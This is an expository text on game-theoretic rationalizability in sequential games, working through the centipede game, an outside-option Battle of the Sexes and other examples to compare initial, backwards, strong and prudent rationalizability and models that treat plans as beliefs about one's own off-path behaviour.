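# Rationalizability when players cannot predict their own behaviour off the path of play

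## Strategies and the moves that are never made

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what several people choose. Game theorists call these people players and give each player a number for every possible ending, called a payoff, which is higher the more the player likes that ending. They have mainly predicted play in two ways. Some look for an equilibrium, a steady pattern that no player has a reason to leave. Others ask which choices a player could defend by reasoning about how the other players reason, and call those choices rationalizable. This test is fairly simple when everybody moves once and at the same time. It is harder when players move in turn, because a player's strategy then includes moves at points the player may never reach, including some that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Game theorists usually assume that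 players know what they would do at these points.

### A game with three moves

In a sequential game, players move in some order and may learn about earlier moves before choosing their own. An information set describes what a player knows when it is their turn to move. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines it formally as a set of histories (sequences of earlier moves) that the player cannot tell apart. The same moves must be available after every history in the set, since otherwise the player could use the available moves to distinguish between histories. When players see all earlier moves, each information set contains a single history.

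The example below is a short version of a game that Rosenthal (1981) made well known in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* and that later writers named the centipede. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue.

| Move | Player | Payoffs after "stop" (Ann, Bob) | After "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves |
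| Second | Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Third | Ann | 3, 1 | the game ends with 2, 4 |

The path of play is the sequence of moves that the players actually make. If Ann stops at once, the path is that one move, and Bob's turn and Ann's second turn are off it. A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the player's beliefs about the others.

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move to its first. At the third move Ann compares 3 with 2 and stops. Bob, if he foresees this, compares the 2 he gets by stopping with the 1 he would get by continuing, and stops too. Ann foresees that, compares 1 with 0, and stops at the first move. She ends with 1 and Bob with nothing, although both would do better if the game reached the third move.

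As Osborne explains, players can work back through the whole game in this way if none of them is indifferent between any two endings. The game above meets this condition, since all four of Ann's payoffs differ, and so do Bob's. If stopping at the third move gave Ann 2 instead of 3, she would have no reason to prefer either option, and Bob could not work out whether continuing would bring him 1 or 4. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that whenever one player is indifferent between the results of two moves, so is everybody else.

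### Why the third move has to be in the strategy

A strategy is a rule that gives a move at every information set of a player. Ann has two information sets with two options at each, so she has four strategies: stop then stop, stop then continue, continue then stop, and continue then continue. The two that begin with "stop" still specify a move at her second information set, which she cannot reach if she stops at the first. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) make this point with a game of the same shape in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, and remark that a strategy therefore differs from what people ordinarily mean by a plan of action.

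The extra entry makes no difference to the result of the game. Whatever Bob does, "stop then stop" and "stop then continue" both end the game at once with payoffs of 1 and 0. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) proves more generally that two strategies lead to the same ending against every possible opponent exactly when they allow the same points of the game to be reached and agree on the move at each of those points. Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, does not separate Ann's two strategies either, since each forms an equilibrium with Bob's "stop". Osborne and Rubinstein concede that anyone interested only in Nash equilibrium could use a shorter definition of a strategy that leaves out the impossible moves.

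A strategy includes moves that are never made because other decisions, such as Bob's, depend on them. Let q be the probability he gives to Ann continuing at the third move. Continuing then gives him an expected payoff of (1 − q) × 1 + q × 4 = 1 + 3q, and stopping gives him 2 for certain, so he should continue if q is above one third. Bob therefore needs a belief about what Ann would do at the third move to evaluate his options, even if she stops at once and never makes that move.

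Ann also needs a belief about what she would do at the third move. It matters indirectly, because she has to guess what Bob will do and therefore what he expects of her, and directly, because it affects her own expected payoff. Let r be the probability that Bob continues. If Ann expects that she would stop at the third move, continuing at the first is worth 3r to her, which beats the sure payoff of 1 when r is above one third. If she expects that she would continue at the third move, continuing at the first is worth only 2r, so r has to be above one half. When r is 0.4, she does better to continue at the first move in the first case (1.2 against 1) and to stop in the second (0.8 against 1), though the cases differ only in what she believes about herself.

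Rosenthal proposed that a player should attach a probability to every later choice in the game and then reason backwards, and he already allowed that players might treat their own later choices as random. In his illustration, everybody expects the better of two options to be chosen with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. At the second player's next-to-last turn in his longer game, stopping is worth 9. Continuing is worth 8.66 if that player trusts himself to choose correctly at the end, and about 8.64 if he thinks he is as likely to slip as anybody else, so self-doubt lowers the value of continuing by only about 0.02. On either assumption, the probability of continuing grows as the calculation moves back towards the start of the game, and it reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first move. In this example, doubt about the other player is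 enough to overturn the backward-induction solution, and doubt about oneself adds little. The three-move game with r at 0.4 shows that this need not hold in general.

### What a strategy describes

Game theorists have interpreted the second "stop" in Ann's strategy "stop then stop" in several ways, and the formal definition of a strategy fits all of them.

The second "stop" in Ann's strategy may be a statement of fact about her, that she would stop if the third move ever came. Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, connects this reading with the account of counterfactuals developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, the statement is true if Ann stops in the possible world most similar to the actual one among those in which she reaches the third move. Bonanno objects that there is often no evident way to decide which world that is. In the three-move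 game, Ann reaches her second turn only if she did not stop at her first. The most similar world in which this happens could be one where her hand slipped, or one where she cares less about her own payoff than Bob supposed. Osborne sets out a version of the factual reading that relies on slips, in which the second "stop" is what Ann does if she has continued by mistake and Bob has continued after her. He finds this strained in games where some points come up only after a long series of mistakes.

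Ann's strategy may instead describe her plan. *Sequential Games* presents a strategy both as a description of behaviour and as a plan, and notes that the two coincide for a player who would always carry out the plan. They also necessarily coincide in the textbook's story in which each player gives the strategy to a trustworthy agent, or writes it into a computer program, which then plays the game. A player who only has the plan in mind has no such guarantee. The plan interpretation is also odd because someone who intends to stop at once has no obvious use for a plan about what to do after not stopping. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, treat the plan as a set of beliefs that players hold about their own behaviour, so the entry for the third move can at least describe a belief.

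The second "stop" may instead describe what other people expect. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that a strategy's entries for situations it rules out are the other players' beliefs about what the player would do after departing from the plan. In the centipede, Ann's third move is then Bob's belief about her. This explains well why the entry is in the analysis, since Bob needs that belief for his calculation. Osborne and Rubinstein also point out two problems. People do not normally choose beliefs, least of all other people's, so it is awkward to say that Ann "chooses" her strategy. And with three or more players, a single entry for Ann's third move means that everybody else holds the same belief about it.

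The longest-standing criticism of the plan reading comes from Rubinstein's *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991). He argued that theorists use the term "strategy" in a way that doesn't match its conventional interpretation, and that the mismatch leads to confusion. He discussed games in which players act more than once, games with mixed strategies (in which a player's choice is random), and games with limited memory. He endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy contains both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. On this view, Ann's plan is just "stop", and the entry for the third move is part of her reasons. She stops because Bob would stop, and he would stop because he expects her to stop at the third move.

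All these readings agree as long as Ann would do what she plans and Bob expects her to do it. Suppose she plans to stop at the third move and Bob expects this, but she would continue if the game got there. A model with a single entry for the third move cannot represent this case, because her behaviour there is "continue" while her plan and Bob's expectation are both "stop".

### Rationalizability when everybody moves once

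Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced rationalizability in 1984, independently of each other, for players who reason about one another without any experience of how the game usually goes. Osborne states the idea for simultaneous games as follows. A choice is rational if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do. It is rationalizable if it is also consistent with the player believing that the others are rational, believing that they believe this of each other, and so on without end. One of his examples, with Ann choosing the row and Bob the column, is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects can each stay quiet or inform on the other:

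| Ann \ Bob | Quiet | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Inform** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bob does better by informing whatever Ann does (3 against 2 if she is quiet, 1 against 0 if she informs). No belief could justify his staying quiet, so the first round of elimination removes that option. Ann's option of staying quiet survives the first round because it is a best reply if she thinks Bob will stay quiet with probability at least one half. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she must give his staying quiet probability zero, and if he informs she gets 1 by informing and 0 by staying quiet. The second round therefore removes her option of staying quiet, and informing is the only rationalizable choice for each player.

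In finite games this elimination leaves exactly the rationalizable choices, because a choice is not a best reply to any belief if and only if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of choices, is better against everything the others might do. (Bernheim and Pearce restricted players to beliefs that treat the opponents' choices as independent, which matters only with three or more players.) The predictions can be very weak. If no choice in the game is beaten by such an alternative, every choice is rationalizable.

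In the example, Ann compared two rows using only her beliefs about Bob, so she did not need to predict her own choice. Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, do include a player's belief about her own choice in the definition. If she believes that she is about to play a certain strategy, and that no other would serve her better, then she plays it. This is harmless in a simultaneous game because the belief concerns only what she is about to do. Bonanno observes that such a game has no unreached information sets, so it is clear what it means to say that a player plays a given strategy.

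Assuming that players know their own strategies is substantive when they move more than once. Halpern and Moses discuss a one-player game in which the player sees a random event, left or right, and then either stops for a fixed payoff or goes on. If she goes on, she forgets the event and is later asked which it was. If her strategy was to go on only after "right", and she knows this, she can infer the event from the fact that she is still playing. If she does not know her strategy, she has to guess.

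The centipede game raises a different problem. If each player had to hand a complete strategy to an agent beforehand, the game would be simultaneous, and the same elimination would apply. It removes "continue then continue" for Ann, because a mixture of stopping at once (with probability one quarter) and "continue then stop" (three quarters) is better for her whatever Bob does. After that it removes nothing. Bob's "continue" survives because it does him no harm if he is certain that Ann will stop at once, although it is a poor choice if his turn comes and Ann would stop after him. Ann's "stop then continue" survives alongside "stop then stop" because the two give her the same payoff whatever Bob does. Eliminating more strategies requires assumptions about what Bob would believe if he found that he had the move, and about what Ann believes she would do at a point she does not intend to reach.

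Bonanno doubts that a theory of rational play has to settle what would happen at points that the players never reach. He discusses a game, due to Andrés Perea, in which one player can end the game at once or enter a second stage with an opponent. Two established ways of reasoning both lead to the prediction that she ends it, but they differ on what the opponent would have done. He asks why a theory should have to settle that difference if the aim is to predict what people do. His own models include beliefs only at the points that play reaches. But a player deciding at such a point whether to continue still has some belief about how the game would end if she did, and in Ann's case that belief covers a later move of her own. The belief could be wrong, and if she stops she will never find out. This raises the question of which predictions require players to be right about their own unreached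 moves.

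## What players believe after a move they did not expect

In the three-move centipede game, Bob's best choice depends on q, the probability he assigns to Ann continuing at the third move. If he thought from the start that she might continue at her first turn, he can work out q from his earlier beliefs. If he was certain that she would stop, those beliefs don't determine q, and he has to form a new belief once she continues. Versions of rationalizability for sequential games differ in what they allow a player in Bob's position to believe.

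### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

A player using Bayes' rule derives a later belief from an earlier one by division. Suppose Bob first gives probability 0.9 to Ann stopping at once, 0.06 to "continue then stop" and 0.04 to "continue then continue". When she continues, he divides each of the last two probabilities by their sum, 0.1, and gets 0.6 and 0.4. So q is 0.4, and because this is above one third, he continues.

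Now suppose he starts out certain that she will stop. If she continues, the same calculation requires him to divide zero by zero, so his earlier belief does not determine his new one. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, call a change of belief updating when the player has seen something he thought possible, and revision when he has found out that his earlier belief was false.

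Game theorists deal with this by giving each player a conditional belief system, which is a separate probability distribution for every point of the game, including points that the player at first considers impossible. At each point, the distribution gives probability one to whatever the player knows there. The distributions also have to satisfy the chain rule. Write μ(E | C) for the probability of E given C, and let E be a special case of D, and D a special case of C. Then

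μ(E | C) = μ(E | D) × μ(D | C).

In the first example, C covers everything Ann might do, D is the event that she continues at her first turn, and E is the event that she continues at both turns. The rule gives 0.04 = 0.4 × 0.1. If Bob was certain that she would stop at her first turn, the rule gives 0 = μ(E | D) × 0, which is true for any value of μ(E | D), so he can believe anything about her next move without breaking the rule.

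The chain rule applies again once Bob has formed his new belief. Suppose Ann has three turns in a longer centipede. She surprises Bob by continuing at the first, and he now gives probability 0.5 to her stopping at the second, 0.3 to her continuing there and stopping at the third, and 0.2 to her continuing throughout. If she continues at the second turn, he must divide 0.3 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.5, which gives probability 0.6 to her stopping at the third turn and 0.4 to her continuing. He was free to choose a new belief when she surprised him, but he must then update it by the chain rule until she makes another move to which he gave probability zero.

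### Strong belief and full belief

A player *strongly believes* a statement if he is certain of it at every point of the game that does not contradict it. He *fully believes* it if he is certain of it at every point. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) compare a strong belief to a working hypothesis, which a player adopts at the start and keeps until the evidence refutes it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker independently developed a similar notion.

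Bob can strongly believe that Ann will stop at her first turn. Strong belief requires him to be certain of this only at the start, because once she continues, the statement is false and the requirement no longer applies. He cannot fully believe it, because he would then have to be certain of it even at his own turn, after seeing her continue. Battigalli and De Vito therefore use full belief for statements about how people think, such as the statement that Ann's plan is the best one given her beliefs. Their framework allows people to depart from their plans, so no move can refute such a statement.

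### The three procedures

Initial, backwards and strong rationalizability all eliminate strategies in rounds, as in simultaneous games. In the first round, a strategy survives if some conditional belief system makes it a best reply at every point where the player moves. In each later round, the player must also be certain, at the start of the game, that the others are using strategies that survived the previous round. The three versions differ in what a player must believe after an unexpected move.

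| Version | What a surprised player must believe |
|---|---|
| Initial | Anything that satisfies the chain rule |
| Backwards | From here on, the others will move as some surviving strategy prescribes, even if no surviving strategy leads to this point |
| Strong | The others are using surviving strategies, if any of those lead to this point; if none do, they are using strategies from the latest earlier round that has some that do |

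Ben-Porath, in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games* (1997), and Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999) studied the assumptions behind the initial version. Antonio Penta and Andrés Perea independently proposed the backwards version. David Pearce introduced the strong version, the oldest of the three, in 1984 as "rationalizability in the extensive form", and Pierpaolo Battigalli gave an equivalent definition in 1997. According to *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), standard textbooks still leave it out.

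The last clause of the strong version comes from what Battigalli calls the best-rationalization principle. Bob credits Ann with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that is consistent with her moves so far. If she then makes a move that a player of that degree would not make, he lowers the degree only as far as he must to explain the move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that the surviving strategies are exactly those open to players who are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational and strongly believe in their opponents' rationality, and so on. The proof assumes that the model includes every belief that players could hold about each other.

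In all three versions, a strategy has to be a best reply even at points that the strategy itself rules out. For the initial and strong versions, Battigalli and colleagues show that dropping this requirement changes only parts of a strategy that never affect the path, so the predicted endings stay the same. The backwards version needs the requirement, because its prediction for Bob relies on Ann choosing well at a point she does not expect to reach. Suppose one checked Ann's strategy "stop then continue" only at her first turn. It would survive, since stopping at once is a best reply if she expects Bob to stop. Bob could then respond to a surprise by expecting her to continue at the third move, even though she would lose by doing so, and he might continue himself.

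### One game, three answers

The versions differ in the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Ann can stay out and get 2. (Battigalli and Siniscalchi also give Bob 2 in that case, but his payoff there doesn't affect the analysis.) If she enters, Bob sees this, and they then choose simultaneously between C and M, which Battigalli and De Vito describe as Chopin and Mozart concerts. Both want to go to the same concert, but Ann prefers Chopin and Bob prefers Mozart.

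| Ann \ Bob, after Ann enters | C | M |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The first round is the same in every version. Let p be the probability that Ann gives to Bob choosing C. "Enter, then C" is worth 3p to her, so it survives because it is at least as good as staying out, which is worth 2, when p is two thirds or more. "Enter, then M" is worth 1 − p, which is always less than 2, so the first round removes it. Staying out survives whether she would choose C or M after entering. For example, she stays out when p is one half but would choose C if she entered, and she stays out when p is one tenth but would choose M. Both of Bob's choices survive too. If he gives probability t to Ann choosing C after she enters, C is worth t to him and M is worth 3(1 − t), so he prefers C when t is above three quarters and M when it is below.

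Under initial rationalizability the elimination stops there. In the second round, Bob must start out certain that Ann will not use "enter, then M". If he gives even a tiny probability to "enter, then C", then by the chain rule he becomes certain of C once she enters, and he chooses C. But he may be certain that she will stay out. Her entry then surprises him, t can take any value, and M is still a good reply for some of those values. Bob may therefore choose M, so Ann may stay out.

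Backwards rationalizability does restrict t, but in this game the restriction has no effect, and the procedure again removes nothing after the first round. After Ann enters, Bob must expect her to follow some surviving strategy from that point on. "Stay out, but choose M inside" is a surviving strategy, so he may expect M. He then believes that she meant to stay out, entered anyway, and will now do what she would have planned for this case.

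Under strong rationalizability, the only outcome is that Ann enters and both players choose C. Her only surviving strategy that leads to Bob's turn is "enter, then C", so when he sees her enter he must be certain that she will choose C. This removes his M in the second round. In the third round Ann is certain that he will choose C, so she enters, because entering is worth 3 to her and staying out is worth 2.

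So whether Ann might stay out depends entirely on what Bob may believe after an entry that he thought impossible. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that she can stay out because he would choose M even when both players are rational and, at the start of the game, each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. But if she entered, Bob would not be certain that she is rational.

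Someone who is certain of two things together is normally certain of each, but the same game shows that a player can strongly believe two things together without strongly believing each. Suppose Bob's working hypothesis is that Ann is rational and expects him to choose M. A rational player with that expectation stays out, so her entry refutes the combined hypothesis, and Bob may give up either part. If he gives up her rationality, he is free to choose M. Each part on its own is compatible with her entry, because a rational Ann would enter if she expected C, and an irrational Ann might enter while expecting M. Strongly believing each part would therefore require Bob to keep believing both after she entered, which would be contradictory. The strong procedure starts with rationality alone and adds more specific hypotheses afterwards, so Bob continues to believe that Ann is rational and gives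 up the idea that she expected M.

### Games in which players see every move

The versions agree more closely when players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, provided the game has no relevant ties. A relevant tie occurs when a player's choice can decide between two endings that are worth the same to that player. In games without them, the backwards version leaves exactly the backward-induction strategies, as Perea showed. Battigalli showed that the strong version leads to the same path. Away from the path, the strong version can predict something else, as in this game, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi take from Philip Reny:

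| Move | Player | Payoffs after "stop" (Ann, Bob) | After "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 3, 0 | Bob moves |
| Second | Bob | 1, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Third | Ann | 2, 1 | Bob moves again |
| Fourth | Bob | 0, 3 | the game ends with 4, 0 |

By backward induction, both players would stop at every turn. Bob stops at the fourth move because he gets 3 by stopping and 0 by continuing, so Ann stops at the third (2 rather than 0), Bob at the second (2 rather than 1) and Ann at the first (3 rather than 1). The backwards version gives the same answer at every move.

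Under the strong version Ann also stops at once, but Bob would do something different if she didn't. "Continue then stop" gives her at most 2, which is less than the 3 she gets by stopping immediately, so the first round removes it. "Continue then continue" survives that round because it gives her 4 if Bob continues twice, and at that stage she may believe he will. The second round removes it, since a rational Bob stops at the fourth move. None of Ann's surviving strategies now reaches Bob's first turn, so if he does get to move, he has to fall back on the strategies that survived the first round. Of these, only "continue then continue" gives him a turn. He therefore expects Ann to continue at the third move, so he continues at the second in order to stop at the fourth and get 3. The two versions give opposite predictions for the second move, though both imply that play never reaches it.

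The initial version can allow other paths too. Ben-Porath studied what can happen if, at the beginning of the game, the players are certain that everybody is rational, certain that everybody is certain of it, and so on. He proved that in a typical game of this kind, the possible endings are those that remain after one deletes every weakly dominated strategy and then repeatedly deletes strictly dominated ones, as in simultaneous games. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, and strictly dominated if some alternative is always better.

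In the three-move centipede, this removes only Ann's "continue then continue", as the elimination for simultaneous games did. Bob's "continue" is then weakly but not strictly dominated, so it stays. Three of the four endings remain possible, all except the one in which both players continue throughout.

The beliefs behind this are fairly plausible. Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. When she continues, he concludes that she is less rational than he thought and assigns a probability above one third to her continuing again, so he continues too. Ann, who is perfectly rational, expects this, so she continues at the first move and stops at the third for a payoff of 3.

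Asheim (1999) contrasts this result with one by Robert Aumann, who showed that common *knowledge* of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome. The two results are compatible because Ben-Porath's players have only certainty, which can turn out to be mistaken, and he assumes it only at the start. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits Reny as well with finding that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction.

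### The objection that nothing can test these beliefs

If Ann stays out in the outside-option game, Bob never has to act on his belief about what she would have chosen inside, and nothing that happens can show whether he was right. Yet Ann's reason for staying out depends on that belief. An observer who sees only the play could attribute quite different beliefs to Bob and never see evidence against them.

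Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, makes this point against sequential equilibrium, a widely used concept in which the theorist specifies the players' beliefs along with their strategies. Strategies must be best replies, but beliefs at unreached points may be largely arbitrary, so in practice theorists pick whatever beliefs support the strategies they have in mind. He adds that this is hard to reconcile with the common view of equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention, since players can hardly have a convention about situations that never arise.

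Rationalizability is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection because it does not attribute any particular belief to Bob. A strategy survives if at least one permitted belief supports it, so leaving beliefs unrestricted weakens the predictions. But someone still has to decide which beliefs to permit, and the three answers in the outside-option game differ only because of that decision. One reply is that the decision has observable consequences even if the beliefs do not. The strong version predicts that Ann enters, so if people in Ann's position regularly stay out, either the strong version's assumptions fail or their payoffs are not the ones in the table. This reply does not help in Reny's game, where the versions disagree only about a move that neither predicts anyone will make. Another reply is that one can elicit the beliefs directly. Battigalli and De Vito point out that a player's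 choices among side bets could in principle reveal them, and experimenters have ways of trying this in the laboratory.

Milchtaich's own remedy is to rely only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable belief. In his example, player 1 can take an outside option or choose L or R, and player 2 learns only that player 1 did not take the outside option. Suppose player 2's intended reply is good after R and bad after L. A sequential equilibrium can include this reply if player 2 would believe that player 1 chose R. Milchtaich does not allow this, since believing that player 1 chose L would be just as reasonable. To decide which beliefs are reasonable, he looks for the smallest sets of departures from the players' strategies that would explain how the game got to this point. In the example, a departure to L and a departure to R would each explain it, so the reply has to be good after both.

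In the outside-option game, however, this remedy does not exclude the outcome in which Ann stays out. Suppose her strategy is to stay out and to choose M if inside. If she enters, that single departure is enough to explain why Bob has the move, so he assumes that she otherwise keeps to her strategy and will choose M. His best reply is then to choose M too. Milchtaich also recommends that beliefs about past departures should fit the interests of the player who departed. That seems to count against Bob's belief, because entering and then choosing M is worse for Ann than staying out.

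Some games have no equilibrium that holds up under every reasonable belief. Milchtaich therefore works with sets of strategy profiles and predicts only what all the profiles in a set have in common. For example, if the outside option is player 1's best choice whatever player 2 would do, the set can include different replies by player 2, and every profile in it still ends with player 1 taking the outside option. The objection does not apply to such a game, because the predicted path does not depend on the untested belief.

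### Giving every strategy some probability

Another approach is to assume that players are cautious, meaning that they give every possibility a probability above zero, though they may consider some far less likely than others. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, represents this with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is an infinitesimal, Bob might give probability ε to "enter, then C", ε² to "enter, then M", and the rest to Ann staying out. If she enters, Bayes' rule now gives C the probability ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε), which is infinitely close to one.

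The division gives an answer, but it depends on which strategy got ε and which got ε². If the two were swapped, Bob would be practically certain of M. With infinitesimals, then, what a player believes after a surprise depends on how the player ranked the possible surprises beforehand. De Vito ranks them with a cautious form of strong belief. At every point that does not refute the hypothesis, the player must consider each strategy that fits it infinitely more likely than all those that don't. If Bob's hypothesis is that Ann's strategy survived the first round, he must rank "enter, then C" above "enter, then M".

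Aviad Heifetz and colleagues introduced this solution, prudent rationalizability, in 2021, for games in which players may be unaware of some of the available moves. They defined it by eliminating strategies, and left open whether it could also be defined by narrowing beliefs, as in the strong version. De Vito shows that it can, and that without unawareness it gives the same result as repeatedly deleting all weakly dominated strategies. In the outside-option game, this removes "enter, then M", then Bob's M (which is worse than C if Ann enters and equal if she doesn't), and then staying out. In the three-move centipede, the second round of deletion removes Bob's "continue", and Ann stops at once. Bob's "continue" survives in Ben-Porath's calculation because it deletes weakly dominated strategies only in its first round.

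Caution can also conflict with the best-rationalization principle, because a strategy may survive the strong procedure and still be imprudent. De Vito interprets the prudent version as giving caution priority. When Ann's moves rule out every prudently rationalizable strategy, the others still believe that she is cautious and give up other assumptions about her reasoning.

### When players disagree about what is possible

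In the strong version, Bob draws a conclusion from Ann's entry because he can see only one good reason for it, so he must know which reasons she could have. Suppose he considers it possible that Ann loves Mozart, so that matching on M would be worth 4 to her instead of 1, even though he initially gives this probability zero. "Enter, then M" is a sensible strategy for an Ann who loves Mozart, so when Ann enters, Bob may conclude that she does and choose M. The ordinary Ann, who prefers Chopin, then has reason to stay out, and the prediction no longer holds.

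Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, develop a general theory of disagreements about such lists. Each player has a fixed set of payoffs he considers possible, a view of which payoffs the others consider possible, a view of their views, and so on. They find that arbitrarily small disagreements can bring back outcomes the strong version excludes. A player may have a good reason for a move that her opponent cannot make sense of, because the reason is not on his list or she thinks it isn't. He is then free to believe anything about what she will do next, and she may be able to exploit this.

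A naval battle of 1597 illustrates the problem. The Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels in a narrow strait, where he knew the current would soon reverse. The Japanese commanders did not consider this possible, even after seeing a very able opponent choose to fight at such odds. When the current turned, their ships drifted into one another.

Mistakes about probabilities matter much less. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that the strong version's predictions withstand small errors in the players' initial beliefs, as long as everybody agrees on what is possible. The backwards version withstands both kinds of error because it restricts beliefs at every point of the game, whether or not a player can find a good reason for the moves that led there. They also show that the strong and backwards versions coincide if the list includes, for every strategy, some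 payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others do. Players can then explain any move, so requiring an explanation does not exclude anything.

Restricting the beliefs that players may hold can have a similar effect. Battigalli and Friedenberg examine games played in a setting, such as a society with its own habits, that rules out some beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give an example with the outside-option game. Suppose everybody takes for granted that Ann expects Bob to choose M. A rational Ann then never enters. If she does enter, Bob cannot explain it as a rational choice, so his strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he thinks, and he may choose M. Ann may therefore stay out, although the strong version excludes this when players may hold any belief.

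## A plan as a belief about one's own behaviour

Theorists usually include a full strategy for each player in their description of a sequential game. Even if Ann stops at the first move of the centipede game, the description includes a fact about what she would do at the third. Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, leave such facts out. They record only the moves the players actually make and what the players believe, so Ann's plan for the third move is just one of her beliefs. Their model lets us check how much of the usual prediction depends on assuming facts about moves that nobody makes.

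They argue that a plan can only be a belief, since players do not hand their strategies to machines. If Ann could commit to a plan beforehand, even in secret, that commitment would itself be a move, and the description of the game would have to include it.

### States without strategies

A *state of the world* in this model consists of a path of play and a *type* for each player. A type specifies what a player believes at every point of the game about the path and the other players' types, and these beliefs obey the chain rule. One state of the three-move centipede has the path "Ann stops", a type for Ann and a type for Bob. Ann's type includes what she would expect if play had reached the third move, for example that she would certainly stop. That expectation is her plan for the third move. Bob's expectation about the same move may differ from hers. Neither expectation is right or wrong,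 because the state doesn't specify what Ann would do there.

In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1996) had already described states by behaviour instead of strategies, but he used knowledge where the later model uses probabilities. He found that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction in such models. Bonanno drops the players' beliefs at unreached points as well as their strategies.

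Players in the path-only model are always certain of their own beliefs, including those they would hold after a surprise, but they need not act on those beliefs. For example, there can be a state in which Ann has the move and is certain that she will stop, but she continues.

### Optimal planning and material consistency

To say when a plan is a good one, Battigalli and colleagues first give each action a value. Let h be a point where Ann moves and a an action she can take there. Write β(z | h, a) for the probability she gives to the ending z if she takes a at h, and u(z) for her payoff at that ending. The value of a is then

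V(a | h) = Σ β(z | h, a) × u(z),

where the sum runs over all endings that can follow a. Ann satisfies *optimal planning* if, at every point where she moves, she gives probability zero to her taking any action whose value is below the highest available. It is enough to check one point at a time, since a plan that Ann cannot improve by changing a single move cannot be improved by changing several.

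If Ann believes Bob will continue in the centipede game with probability 0.4, her best first move depends on what she expects to do at the third. Stopping there is worth more to her than continuing, so under optimal planning she plans to stop at the third move and to continue at the first. Optimal planning requires her to expect a sensible choice from herself even at points she does not expect to reach, but it does not imply that she would make that choice.

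Ann is *materially consistent* if, at each of her turns on the path of play, she makes a move to which her plan gave a probability above zero. The name comes from logic, where a material implication is an "if ... then" statement that is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The statement "If play reaches the third move, Ann follows her plan there" is therefore true whenever play stops earlier, and in that case nothing about the third move can make her inconsistent.

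A player who satisfies both conditions is *materially rational*. The term comes from Robert Aumann, who used it for players who choose rationally at the points they actually reach. To predict Bob's behaviour, Ann needs to believe that he satisfies both conditions. She might be certain that he plans optimally and still not know what he will do, because optimal planning is only a condition on his beliefs.

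### Two firms

Ann and Bob each run a firm and choose high or low output. Ann moves first and chooses "up" (high) or "down" (low). Bob sees her choice, then chooses "left" (low) or "right" (high).

| Ann \ Bob's reply | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

By backward induction, Bob replies to "up" with "left" (for a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and to "down" with "right" (3 rather than 2). Ann therefore goes up, which gives her 3 rather than 1. In models with strategies, this result follows if both players are rational and Ann is certain at the start that Bob is rational.

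In the path-only model, these assumptions also allow the path "down, right". Suppose Bob plans to reply "left" to "up" and "right" to "down", which is optimal. Ann goes down and he replies "right" as planned, so he is materially rational. Ann starts out certain that the path will be "down, right" and that Bob has this plan. She also believes that if she went up, he would reply "right". Going up is then worth 0 to her and going down is worth 1, so her optimal plan is to go down. She has this plan and follows it, so she is also materially rational.

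Ann is also certain at the start that Bob is materially rational, meaning that his plan is optimal and he follows it on the path of play. She expects the path "down, right", on which he does follow it. What he would do after "up" is irrelevant because she gives "up" probability zero. For the same reason, the chain rule allows her to expect any reply to it. If she gave "up" a probability of even 0.01, the rule would constrain that expectation. To be certain that Bob is materially rational, she would have to expect "left" after "up". Going up would then be worth 3 to her, and she would no longer plan to go down.

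Ann's fear of going up can take two forms. She may think that Bob plans to reply "left" but would actually do something else. Battigalli and colleagues use this form in their example. Or she may be certain now that Bob's plan is good, but think that if she went up, he would turn out to have a bad plan.

"Down, right" is a Nash equilibrium path. It results if Bob's strategy is to reply "right" whatever Ann does, which amounts to a threat to flood the market at his own expense. In the path-only model, Bob neither makes this threat nor intends to carry it out, but Ann plays "down" because she expects him to flood the market otherwise.

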